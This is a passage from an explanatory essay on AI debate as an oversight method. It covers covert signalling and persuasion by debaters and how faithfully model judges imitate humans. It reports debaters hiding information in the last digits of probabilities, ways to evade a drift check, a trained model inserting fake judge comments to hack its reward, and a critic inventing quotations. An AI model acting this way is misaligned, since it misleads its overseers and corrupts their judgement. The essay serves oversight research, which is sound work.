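Nobody can read a person's judgement like computer code, and Li and colleagues find it implausible that the classical methods would carry over directly. They hope that some weaker assumption about human judgement might help, or that a protocol could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power. The classical methods might in principle work for a model that imitates the judge, because developers have its weights and can write down exactly what it computes. But the proof would then be about the model's outputs, and would not account for any difference between the model and the person.

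### A true answer according to whom?

In all these theorems after 2018, the human oracle decides what is true at the leaves, and the correct answer to the original question is whatever follows from its answers by the agreed rules. This definition is sensible when the leaves are facts that the judge can look up, such as an entry on an invoice, but less reassuring when they are value judgements.

Suppose the comparison of transit designs comes down to whether an hour of a bus passenger's time matters as much as an hour of a motorist's. The judge would once have said yes, but now says no after reading many vivid accounts of delayed drivers. If the developers use this judge as the oracle, "no" is the true answer for the purposes of the theorem, so an honest Alice has to argue for the design that follows from it, and a Bob who defends the judge's earlier view loses. The completeness and soundness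 guarantees all still hold.

The theorems establish that a verdict agrees with what the human oracle's answers imply, not that the oracle's values are sound or uncorrupted. They also assume that the oracle stays fixed throughout the debate, so they no longer apply if reading the debaters' arguments changes how the judge would answer the leaf question.

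## Correct verdicts that still influence the judge

Suppose a debate goes as its designers hope. Alice's claim is true, all her statements are accurate, and the judge rules for her. Alice has still chosen which true statements the judge reads, how they are worded and which come first. To show that the first transit design will open late, she could use the contractors' records on similar projects or interviews with motorists whom the roadworks have been delaying for months. Either would prove her point, but the interviews may also make the judge care more about motorists.

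The guarantees of completeness and soundness concern only the verdict, so they do not distinguish between the two arguments. Research on human communication gives some reason to think the choice between them matters. *JANUS* (2026) summarises evidence that people's judgements can change with the order of the arguments, the precision of the numbers, and which of two equivalent descriptions they read. A speaker can also mislead people using only true statements, which researchers call *paltering*.

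### Choosing among winning arguments

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe this freedom with a model they call *strategic interactive oversight*. It scores each debate twice. The *task objective*, Φ, measures what the debate is supposed to reward, such as whether Alice wins. The *latent objective*, Ψ, measures some other effect of the exchange that a debater might care about. The debater's combined objective is

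Φ + λΨ,

where λ is zero or more and sets how much weight Ψ gets. They then choose a minimum level of task performance, γ, and call a strategy *task-admissible* if its expected Φ is at least γ. The danger is a debater that picks the task-admissible strategy with the highest combined score. It doesn't have to break a rule or bring about a wrong verdict.

Here is how this might look in the transit debate, with invented numbers and γ set at 0.9:

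| Alice's evidence | Φ, her chance of winning | Ψ, shift in the judge's sympathies | Φ + λΨ when λ is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' records | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Interviews with motorists | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| An invented accident report | 0.40 | 1 | 0.50 |

The rule about γ excludes the invented report. Alice then prefers the interviews whenever λ is above 0.02, so even a slight interest in the judge's sympathies determines her choice when two arguments are almost equally likely to win.

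Bob may not prevent this, because he loses when Alice wins but not necessarily when she advances Ψ. The two debaters are often copies of one model, and both might want the judge to favour motorists. That shared interest in Ψ would mean the game is no longer zero-sum. The theoretical model doesn't explain where such an interest would come from, and a debater that had learned in training to care only about winning would have none.

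### Measuring what a transcript gives away

Holland and colleagues need a particular Ψ to prove anything, so they choose the information that a debate reveals about a *hidden variable*, something the judge doesn't have to decide. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the hidden variable is whether neglected maintenance caused the damage. Alice can prove that the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that points towards neglect.

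Let Z be the hidden variable, Q the question under debate, and V everything the judge sees. The measure is

Ψ = I(Z; V | Q),

the *mutual information* between Z and V given Q. This is the average amount by which seeing V reduces an ideal observer's uncertainty about Z, once the observer knows the question. The unit is the bit, and the uncertainty about a fair coin toss is one bit.

A search problem in the paper's appendix shows how a correct answer can reveal additional information. In a version with bolts, 40 of a bridge's bolts are broken, and Alice has to show the judge one of them. If the cause was neglect, 30 of the broken bolts are on the north side and 10 on the south. If the cause was a design fault, the numbers are reversed. The judge starts out thinking the two causes equally likely. Alice picks a broken bolt at random, and it comes from the north side. A judge who knows the pattern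 can now be 75 per cent sure of neglect. This reduces the judge's uncertainty about the cause from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, so one correct answer has disclosed 0.19 bits.

That disclosure was unintentional, but if Alice knows the cause, she can signal it deliberately. She can always show a bolt from the north side if the cause is neglect and one from the south side if it is a design fault. She then discloses the whole bit while still showing only broken bolts.

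### Small biases over many rounds

The main result applies to doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice states at each step the probability that a human would answer yes, and Bob can have the judge check that probability. A biased Alice makes an honest estimate at each step, then adds a small amount Δ if Z has one of its two possible values and subtracts Δ if it has the other. The protocol draws the answers using her stated probabilities, so each answer in the transcript is slightly more likely to be yes in the first case and slightly less likely in the second.

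Bob has to tolerate tiny errors in Alice's probabilities, because honest estimates contain them too. Let K measure how much these errors can change the final answer, and let d be 150K, rounded up. If Alice's bias Δ is below 1/(16d), her chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the chance that the full computation answers yes. When K is 1, this allows a bias of almost 1 in 2,400, but as her bias approaches 1 in 300, Bob starts to notice and she starts to lose.

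Meanwhile, the disclosed information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until it levels off at a substantial share of the uncertainty about Z. Doubling the length of the debate doubles the disclosure, and doubling the bias quadruples it. Suppose the honest probability is one half at every step, and Alice uses a bias of 1 in 2,400. An observer who knows how she encodes Z could then guess it with roughly this accuracy:

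| Steps in the debate | Chance of guessing Z correctly |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51 per cent |
| 10,000 | 53 per cent |
| 100,000 | 60 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 80 per cent |
| 10,000,000 | 99.6 per cent |

So a debate of ordinary length would reveal almost nothing by this route. The proof matters mainly because it shows that checking each step for accuracy doesn't limit how much is revealed in total. It also covers a very narrow channel, the last decimal places of a probability. A single bolt reveals more than 100,000 of these steps do, and a debater who writes in ordinary language has far more to choose from.

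Those decimal places can matter if Bob does object, because the judge then sees Alice's exact figure. If she estimates probabilities from 1,000 samples, her honest estimates have three decimal places. With a bias of 0.0003, she would report 0.6203 for one value of Z and 0.6197 for the other, and anyone who knows the code can read Z from the last digit. Rounding would remove this signal. Holland and colleagues suggest changing the precision of reports and limiting the length of debates and access to transcripts, but they note that each change's effect on correctness needs its own analysis.

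### A check for steady bias

Their own remedy gives Bob a second kind of objection. He can claim that Alice's figures have drifted over the last W steps, even if none of them is wrong enough to challenge by itself:

1. The judge estimates how people really answer at each of the W steps.
2. The judge subtracts each estimate from Alice's figure and averages the differences, keeping their signs.
3. Alice loses if the average differs from zero by at least 1/(4d√W).

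Random errors mostly cancel when averaged, but a steady bias doesn't. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 3/5 of the time. If her bias is always in the same direction and at least 1/(d√W), she wins at most 1 time in 150.

A larger window catches smaller biases but means more work for the judge. With K = 1, the window has to cover 256 steps to be sure of catching a bias of 1 in 2,400. Settling one objection would then take about 11 billion human answers by the paper's formula, compared with about 20 million in the original protocol.

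Alice can also avoid the check by raising one probability and lowering the next. The differences cancel, but an observer who knows the pattern learns just as much. The check also only compares probabilities with human answers, so it can't detect a debater who reports every probability correctly but chooses which true facts to present. Holland and colleagues claim only that the check limits the strategy they studied, not that it guarantees confidentiality.

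### Information, beliefs and values

Disclosing information to a judge is different from changing what the judge wants. If neglect really did damage the bridge, a judge who works this out from the evidence has learned something true and perhaps useful. Ψ is high even though nothing has gone wrong. Ψ also counts information available to an ideal observer, whether or not the actual judge notices it. For example, it can count the last digit of 0.6203, even though a human judge would get nothing from it.

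The judge's values can also change when Ψ is zero. A judge who hears a fortieth account of a delayed motorist may learn nothing new about the cause of the delays, or about any other hidden variable, and still come to care a little less about bus passengers. So a limit on disclosure would forbid some harmless debates and allow some corrupting ones. The model does establish the more general point that a protocol rewarding correct verdicts leaves a debater free to pursue other effects, as long as it loses few debates as a result.

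In a footnote, Holland and colleagues mention an alternative that measures *belief distortion*. Let P be the judge's beliefs about the hidden variable after the debate, and let G be the beliefs that Alice wants the judge to have. Her latent objective is then

Ψ = −D(G ‖ P),

where D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the two sets of beliefs match and grows as they move apart. Suppose Alice wants the judge to be 90 per cent sure of neglect. If the judge is 50 per cent sure, D is 0.53 bits. If her choice of evidence brings the judge to 80 per cent, D falls to 0.05, so Ψ rises by nearly half a bit.

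This second measure comes closer to influence, because it depends on what a particular judge ends up believing and on what somebody wanted them to believe. It still concerns beliefs, but a researcher could apply the same formula to the judge's answers to questions of value, such as how much an hour of a bus passenger's time is worth. The result would be equally large for a sound moral argument and a trick, so it couldn't identify value corruption without a further test of whether the judge would accept the means used to influence them. Holland and colleagues don't prove anything about this measure.

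### A judge who passes on one bit

Using short-lived judges addresses much of this worry. Suppose the judge is a copy of a model, its only output is the ruling, and the system deletes it afterward. Any effect Alice had on the judge's sympathies is deleted with it. If the ruling is correct, everyone else receives the same bit that an unaffected judge would have sent. Influence on this judge can matter only by changing the verdict or through what the verdict teaches the debaters in training.

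*The “AI Debate” Debate*, a 2020 post, proposes an older version of this idea for human judges, in which the moderator sits in a sealed room and the debate ends when they leave. Because the result is settled by then, debaters who care only about winning have no motive to persuade the moderator to do something outside. But a human moderator still leaves with everything they have read, which deleting a model judge would prevent.

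The reply is reasonable, but training complicates it. Both of Alice's arguments earn the same reward, so nothing discourages the interviews. If sympathy makes the judge slightly more likely to rule for her, training will make the interviews more common. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which training debaters with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematics problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. If training allows a debater to lose 1 debate in 100, the debater might also choose which ones to lose. Over a million training debates, that would be 10,000 wrong verdicts, perhaps all on one subject.

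The ruling may also release much more than one bit. In Irving et al.'s scheme, the debaters propose answers and the judge chooses between them, so the user might receive a hundred-page report. If many different reports would have been correct, the judge's single bit doesn't restrict how the winning report affects its reader.

The reply fails more directly under amplification, because the judges pass free text to one another. At the rate implied by Saunders's figures for ordinary English, a 200-word answer can carry about 530 bits. A judge who has come to favour motorists might write an accurate summary that is mostly about them. The system resets that judge, but the summary goes up to the next one. *Lying with Truths* (2026) describes an attack of this general kind, in which model readers draw false conclusions from selected true fragments and other models accept those conclusions as fact.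 Restricting every judge to yes-or-no answers would limit the damage, but a judge comparing two transit designs needs to receive costs, reasons and warnings.

People also read these transcripts. Some train or check the model judge, and auditors may read thousands of transcripts after a problem appears. Unlike the judge, these people are not deleted at the end of the day, so a transcript can have a lasting influence on them. Holland and colleagues recommend treating a transcript as an output with its own risks, not only as evidence for a verdict.

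### How well AI persuades people

How much this matters depends on how much a text can change its readers' views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

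| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, with messages of around 55 words instead of 294.

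Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes mostly from the amount of information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, and about 12 when the researchers restricted it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when claims were inaccurate.

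The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A single conversation therefore seems to have only a small lasting effect. That is mildly reassuring about someone who reads one transcript, but we can infer little from it about an auditor who reads them daily, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

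### Persuasion that keeps to the truth

In those experiments, nothing stopped a persuader from making false claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested a restriction closer to the one in debate. Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. When the standard GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100. When the researchers also told it to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.55 points.

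Part of that drop came from conversations in which the model argued against the theory instead of for it. In the conversations where it followed the instruction, the effect was 64 per cent as large as without the restriction. A fact-checking model still rated 5.9 per cent of the claims false, but most were accurate, and people still moved towards theories that were nearly always wrong. Costello and colleagues conclude that the truth of each statement may be only weakly related to the truth of the conclusion it supports. They warn that paltering could threaten human oversight, because a fact-checker has no false statement to flag.

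Monitoring for misleading statements is harder than monitoring for false ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and model raters looked for several kinds of statement in persuasive conversations. Both agreed least about which statements were technically true but misleading. A judge who tried to penalise Alice for slanted evidence would have the same difficulty, and Bob could exploit it by falsely accusing her of slanting the evidence.

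In the conspiracy experiments, after a second conversation rebutted the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. Bob might do something similar for a judge, but when everything Alice has said is true, he has less to rebut and would have to supply what she left out.

### From a conversation to a debate

These persuaders had no opponent and could introduce whatever they liked. A debate judge hears both sides, and in the later protocols may see only one disputed step. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, showing the judge only that step should greatly reduce it. Keeping statements short is a weaker protection, since the restricted AI in Hackenburg's experiment still moved people by about ten points, roughly as much as the coached debaters did. The experiments also tested persuasion on people, while most judges in a working system would be models.

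Carro and colleagues tested structured debates, with 507 human judges across all their experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a claim about an unfamiliar technology, in three turns each of at most 100 words. The share of judges who chose the right answer rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate. A single AI adviser produced no improvement. Results were mixed when models were the judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be chance. So an opponent seems to help people reach correct verdicts, which supports the claim about Φ.

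One experiment by Carro and colleagues comes close to measuring a Ψ. After a debate on one question, judges answered a different question about the same technology. The share of correct answers rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. Carro and colleagues describe this as a benefit that carries over to related questions, but the increase was not statistically significant. The questions were also factual, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight, so the answers would not have revealed a change in what the judges cared about.

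## Whether the imitation of the human stays faithful

A proof about a human judge applies to a working scheme only if the model that replaces the human behaves as the human would. Below, H is the human and H′ is the model trained on records of H's decisions.

### One more premise

Let an input x be everything a judge sees, including the question, any debate about it and any answers from below. The missing premise is then:

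for every input x that the scheme produces, the answers of H′ differ from those of H by at most δ.

People don't always answer the same question the same way, so the comparison has to use probabilities. One suitable measure is the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that H and H′ give to any set of answers. If the person would approve a transit design 70 per cent of the time and the model 68 per cent of the time, the distance is 0.02.

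The δ required depends on how many judgements go into an output. Replacing H with H′ in m judgements changes the probability of any outcome by at most mδ. For a debate that ends in a single ruling, the limit is therefore δ. For the tree of 88,573 judges, keeping the change below 1 per cent requires a δ of 1 in 9 million, as before, unless the tree can tolerate some wrong answers.

The hard part is covering every input that the scheme produces, because the inputs depend on the model. H′ writes many of the subquestions itself, and debaters adapt to whatever judge they train against. Developers therefore can't list these inputs in advance and collect the person's answers.

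H′ may also have weaknesses that H lacks. Christiano's argument from complexity relies on testing whether simple questions can corrupt a person. Even if 100 million questions left the person unharmed, one of them might still make H′ fail. However, a model is much cheaper to test than a person.

### Where the model and the human come apart

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) explains that a learned model of what people consider better or worse is accurate only where developers have applicable data. A question near the root of the transit tree, such as which design is more useful, resembles questions people often discuss. Far below it, under meta-execution, a judge might see "Is [x] something that a person could [y]?", where [x] and [y] are pointers. Hardly anyone has written sentences like that, so H′ has to rely on records that developers collected for the purpose. If they sampled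 those records in proportion to how often each kind of question came up, they may have none for the rare branches.

Repeated distillation can turn small differences into large ones. Let eₙ be the share of answers after n rounds that differ from what a tree of real people would have given. Suppose each round adds new differences at a rate δ, and each old difference leads to L new ones on average. Then roughly

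eₙ₊₁ = L·eₙ + δ.

If each judge relies on three answers and any wrong one spoils the result, L is 3. When 1 in 1,000 answers differ at the start and δ is also 1 in 1,000, the share that differ reaches about 36 per cent after five rounds. If judges notice most bad answers, so that L is 0.3, the share settles at about 0.14 per cent. Retraining H′ on fresh human decisions limits δ but doesn't remove differences already in the answers H′ receives.

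Debaters cause a different problem because they gain from finding the places where H′ is wrong. Suppose H′ agrees with H on 99.9 per cent of ordinary debates, and half of the disagreements favour Alice. She is defending a false claim that H would reject however she put it. If each phrasing is like a fresh draw from those debates, the chance that at least one of n phrasings wins is 1 − 0.9995ⁿ:

| Phrasings Alice can try | Chance that at least one wins |
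|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 per cent |
| 100 | 4.9 per cent |
| 1,000 | 39 per cent |
| 10,000 | 99.3 per cent |

The average accuracy of H′ is 99.9 per cent in every row. But H′ disagrees with H every time Alice wins with this claim, so its accuracy on those debates is zero. Alice doesn't need to know what H would have said, because training rewards whichever phrasing wins and makes similar ones more common. Real phrasings aren't independent, and on some topics H′ may reject them all. A developer can't identify those topics from a good average score.

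### Training against a judge that never changes

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of search at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's verdicts provide the reward, to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and its weights stayed fixed. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

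In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She had learned to insert comments that pretended to be from the judge or Bob. Thirty per cent of the way through training, she did this about 90 per cent of the time, and by 60 per cent she almost always did. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Averaging eight verdicts on each solution didn't prevent this. Resetting the judge wouldn't either, since the judge was frozen and did worse only because of what Alice had learned to write.

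The researchers then added Bob, a second role played by the same model. Bob criticised Alice's solution and gained whatever reward she lost. With Bob added, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent in the baseline and 77.3 per cent when the reward was based on the correct answers. The gain is modest, but her accuracy also held up as training continued. That would matter on a task with no known answers, where developers couldn't tell when to stop training.

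These results depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. At 150 words, Bob wrote more aggressively and occasionally dominated the game, but Alice's accuracy remained stable. The researchers think exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. But a tight limit prevents Bob from explaining a subtle mistake properly.

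The reward shaped Bob's behaviour more than his instructions did. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to find fault with them anyway. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, Bob routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and this judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice rebut him brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge.

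Another test used the correct answers to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict. He improved only slowly, although a version of him trained just to classify solutions learned to do so accurately. So the obstacle seems to have been the judge rather than Bob's ability to tell which solutions were correct.

No person judged these transcripts, so the experiment measures how far the judge strayed from the correct answers but doesn't show whether a human would have made the same errors. A mathematician who found a comment posing as their own verdict in the middle of a proof would probably become suspicious, but people may well share the judge's preference for length. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI lost its persuasive lead over human debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. If people do share the preference, a perfect imitation would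 copy it, and developers would need the word limit for the human judge as well.

### People and models reading debates on the same questions

The debates of Carro and colleagues allow a more direct comparison of human and model judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Debate helped the human judges, but the results for model judges were mixed, perhaps partly because the models could already identify many of the true statements without debate.

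To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the models beliefs like those of the human participants. About half the people began with a false general view of the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. The researchers told the models to hold either the true view or the false one, which brought their starting accuracy down to around 50 per cent:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
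|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 per cent | 57.6 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3 per cent | 60.1 per cent |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 per cent | 60.9 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5 per cent | 53.8 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5 per cent | 52.5 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3 per cent | 50.8 per cent |

Only the first three changes were statistically significant. Someone who tested debate on people and then replaced them with one of these models would have expected a gain of 16 points, but the actual result would have ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 10, depending on the model.

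The people and the models also differed in a way that the averages don't show. Among people, debate corrected far more beliefs than it reversed. When Claude Sonnet 4 was assigned the false view, debate reinforced that view, and its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent, but it still gave the wrong answer about four times in five. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if given good enough reasons. A model that puts the first instruction ahead of the second will rarely change its answer.

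Panels of models also behaved differently from panels of people. People's accuracy hardly changed when they discussed a debate in groups after reading it. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, whereas a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7 per cent of the time. Making the copies reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent, which suggests that reliability amplification could fail among copies of one judge. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the right answer was more likely to spread than the wrong one.

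These experiments are limited because the researchers wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them, and the questions needed little reasoning. The debaters also argued fixed positions and had no training against these particular judges, so the results describe only ordinary debates. The gap between people and models might be much wider in the most misleading debates a debater could produce.

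### Checking a claim or repeating it

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a model judge benefits from a critic. In each test, a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In one condition, the strong model defended its answer alone. In the other, a second copy acted as critic and could agree or disagree. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

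The researchers' companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, also reports how often the judge checked the work for itself, counting only the cases in which its verdict was correct:

| Debater and judge | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88 per cent | 91 per cent |
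| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99 per cent | 98 per cent |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67 per cent | 53 per cent |

The first three gains were statistically significant. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. Judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had written.

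In one failure, a program gave the wrong output when its input was 0, and the critic correctly pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that included a special case for 0, which the program did not contain, and rejected the objection with high confidence. The judge already had all the evidence, so a longer debate would probably not have helped. Removing the later rebuttals also made almost no difference in the pairs where debate worked. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped a weakened judge, but their debaters were training against that judge, whereas Elasky and colleagues tested models without such training.

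An imitation of the person could learn to skip the checking, and ordinary tests would miss this. If the critic is right in 98 per cent of the training records, and the person always checks and reaches the right verdict, a model that always sides with the critic agrees with the person 98 per cent of the time. Once a critic learns to lie, the model disagrees with the person on every lie. To tell a model that checks from one that doesn't, developers need records in which the critic is wrong, and they need to look at how the model reached its verdicts.

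Elasky and colleagues regard their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. The larger Qwen judge's gain also depended on its instructions, falling from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. A test of faithfulness would therefore apply to a model together with its prompt, and developers would have to repeat it if they changed either.

In all three sets of experiments, the questions had answers that the researchers could check, and none asked judges to weigh a bus passenger's time against a motorist's. The judges were also general language models, not models trained on one person's decisions. Such training might bring a model closer to the person on familiar questions, but these experiments give no reason to expect that the model would withstand a debater searching for the remaining differences. They do suggest that developers can't apply evidence about human judges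 to models without testing the models too.

### Imitating a particular person

Research on "digital twins", models that answer as specific people would, comes closer to the imitation that these schemes need. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites interview-based models of 1,052 people that predicted survey answers 86 per cent as well as the people's own earlier answers did. In another project, Twin-2K, models of 2,058 people were right 71.7 per cent of the time. The people matched their own earlier answers only about 82 per cent of the time, so the models reached about 88 per cent of the human benchmark, and no imitation could be expected to do much better than 82 per cent.

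Wang and colleagues then asked whether the Twin-2K models could predict how one person differs from another, using 12 behavioural experiments in which each participant saw one of two versions of a question. In an experiment on framing, changing the wording had a fairly similar effect on people's answers (0.76 standard deviations) and the models' answers (0.94). But among people who saw the same version, the correlation between a person's answer and their model's was 0.003, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. Random variation in people's answers limits how high the correlation could go, but probably doesn't explain a figure this close to zero. In a further test, newer models and fuller descriptions of each person improved some results, but not reliably.

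In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts didn't consistently help. The models did best on people near the middle of each scale and worse on those at the extremes, often giving them scores close to the average. The study tested older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so newer ones may do better.

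A safety argument might work for many questions if H′ answered as a typical sensible person would, rather than as one specific individual would. But Christiano's briefed test subject and Saunders's Bob are unusually cautious, so an imitation that drifted towards the average would lose some of the caution that the argument depends on, even if its answers to everyday questions remained accurate.

These studies mostly relied on descriptions of a person, whereas H′ would learn from thousands of that person's decisions on the actual task. Wang and colleagues cite work in which training on people's recorded behaviour improved predictions of what they did next, so H′ could be considerably better than the imitations in these studies. It is also uncertain what a faithful imitation should match. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that researchers have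 barely examined the human judgements on which alignment training relies.

### Tests of faithfulness

The most direct test is to give the person a random sample of the inputs that H′ has handled and compare their answers with those of H′. The sample should come from the system as it currently runs and include enough questions from deep in the tree. The person should also answer some questions twice. If their two answers match 82 per cent of the time, a model that matches their answers 82 per cent of the time may be doing as well as possible.

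Wang and colleagues describe a way to combine a small number of human answers with many from a model. In its simplest form, the estimate is

(average of the model's answers) + (average of human answer minus model answer, on the sample).

Suppose H′ approves 70 per cent of 10,000 leaf answers, and in a sample of 500 the person approves 4 points fewer than H′ does. The corrected estimate is 66 per cent. This estimate can be accurate overall, but it doesn't identify which of the other 9,500 answers were wrong, and the outcome of a debate may depend on one of them. The sample also has to represent the questions H′ is judging. If developers measured the 4-point gap before the debaters learned to exploit H′, the correction may be far too small afterwards.

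Random samples are poor at finding rare failures, so developers can instead reward a debater for finding inputs on which H′ and the person disagree. Confirming each disagreement requires the person's answer. Developers could reduce the number of answers needed by training two imitations separately and showing the person only the questions on which they disagree, but this would miss mistakes that both imitations make. A search that finds no disagreements is also weak evidence that the imitation is faithful if the debater is not good at searching. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that an experiment with randomly chosen debaters might find that honesty wins simply because none of them had practised enough to lie well.

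The imitation's faithfulness is especially hard to test on corrupting texts. To find out how the person would respond to such a text, somebody has to show it to them. If the text corrupts them, a faithful imitation would copy their corrupted answer. The imitation should instead be compared with what the person would have wanted before reading the text, which a label collected afterwards doesn't record. Developers could use milder texts that people agree to read, but they would have to assume that H′ responds similarly to stronger ones.

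The third kind of evidence is that H′ declines to answer unfamiliar questions and passes them to the person. Developers could also use the person's answers to keep training the model. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that a system which recognises its own limits can usually fall back on doing nothing while people gather more information. If H′ passed on 1 per cent of the questions in the 88,573-judge tree, the person would have about 886 to answer, which would take about 148 hours at ten minutes each.

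Confidence can help determine when a judge should abstain. In one pooled sample of human verdicts from Carro and colleagues' debate and deliberation experiments, 61.3 per cent were correct. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75 per cent were correct, but these made up only 27.6 per cent of the sample. The same threshold might work less well for a model under attack, because a debater can search for inputs that are familiar to H′ but that it still gets wrong. The judge that imagined a special case for 0 was highly confident, so a confidence threshold would not have excluded its verdict.

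## A safety case for debate, premise by premise

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written them, and several AI companies have committed to producing something similar for future systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a safety case for a particular context of training or use, so a good case for a model that works in a sealed data centre does not show that the same model is safe when it answers the public.

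In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case for a system trained through debate. They break the top claim into smaller claims until each rests on a piece of evidence, and they list *defeaters*, which are possible facts that would undermine the support for a claim. Much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they say the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

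### The setting and the top claim

In the sketch, an AI company uses a model somewhat more capable than people to help with AI research. One copy, the *oracle*, discusses ideas with the developers but can't run code. Another copy, the *agent*, works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent a question and let it work for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take a person one or two weeks. They receive something like a research paper and then reset the data centre.

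The top claim is that the agent is honest enough not to cause an unacceptable outcome, where "honest" means only that its answers are correct. Four key claims support it:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
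4. With that error rate, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

All four premises have to be true. If a developer is 90 per cent sure of each, their confidence in the whole argument should be between 60 and 90 per cent, depending on how much the possible failures overlap.

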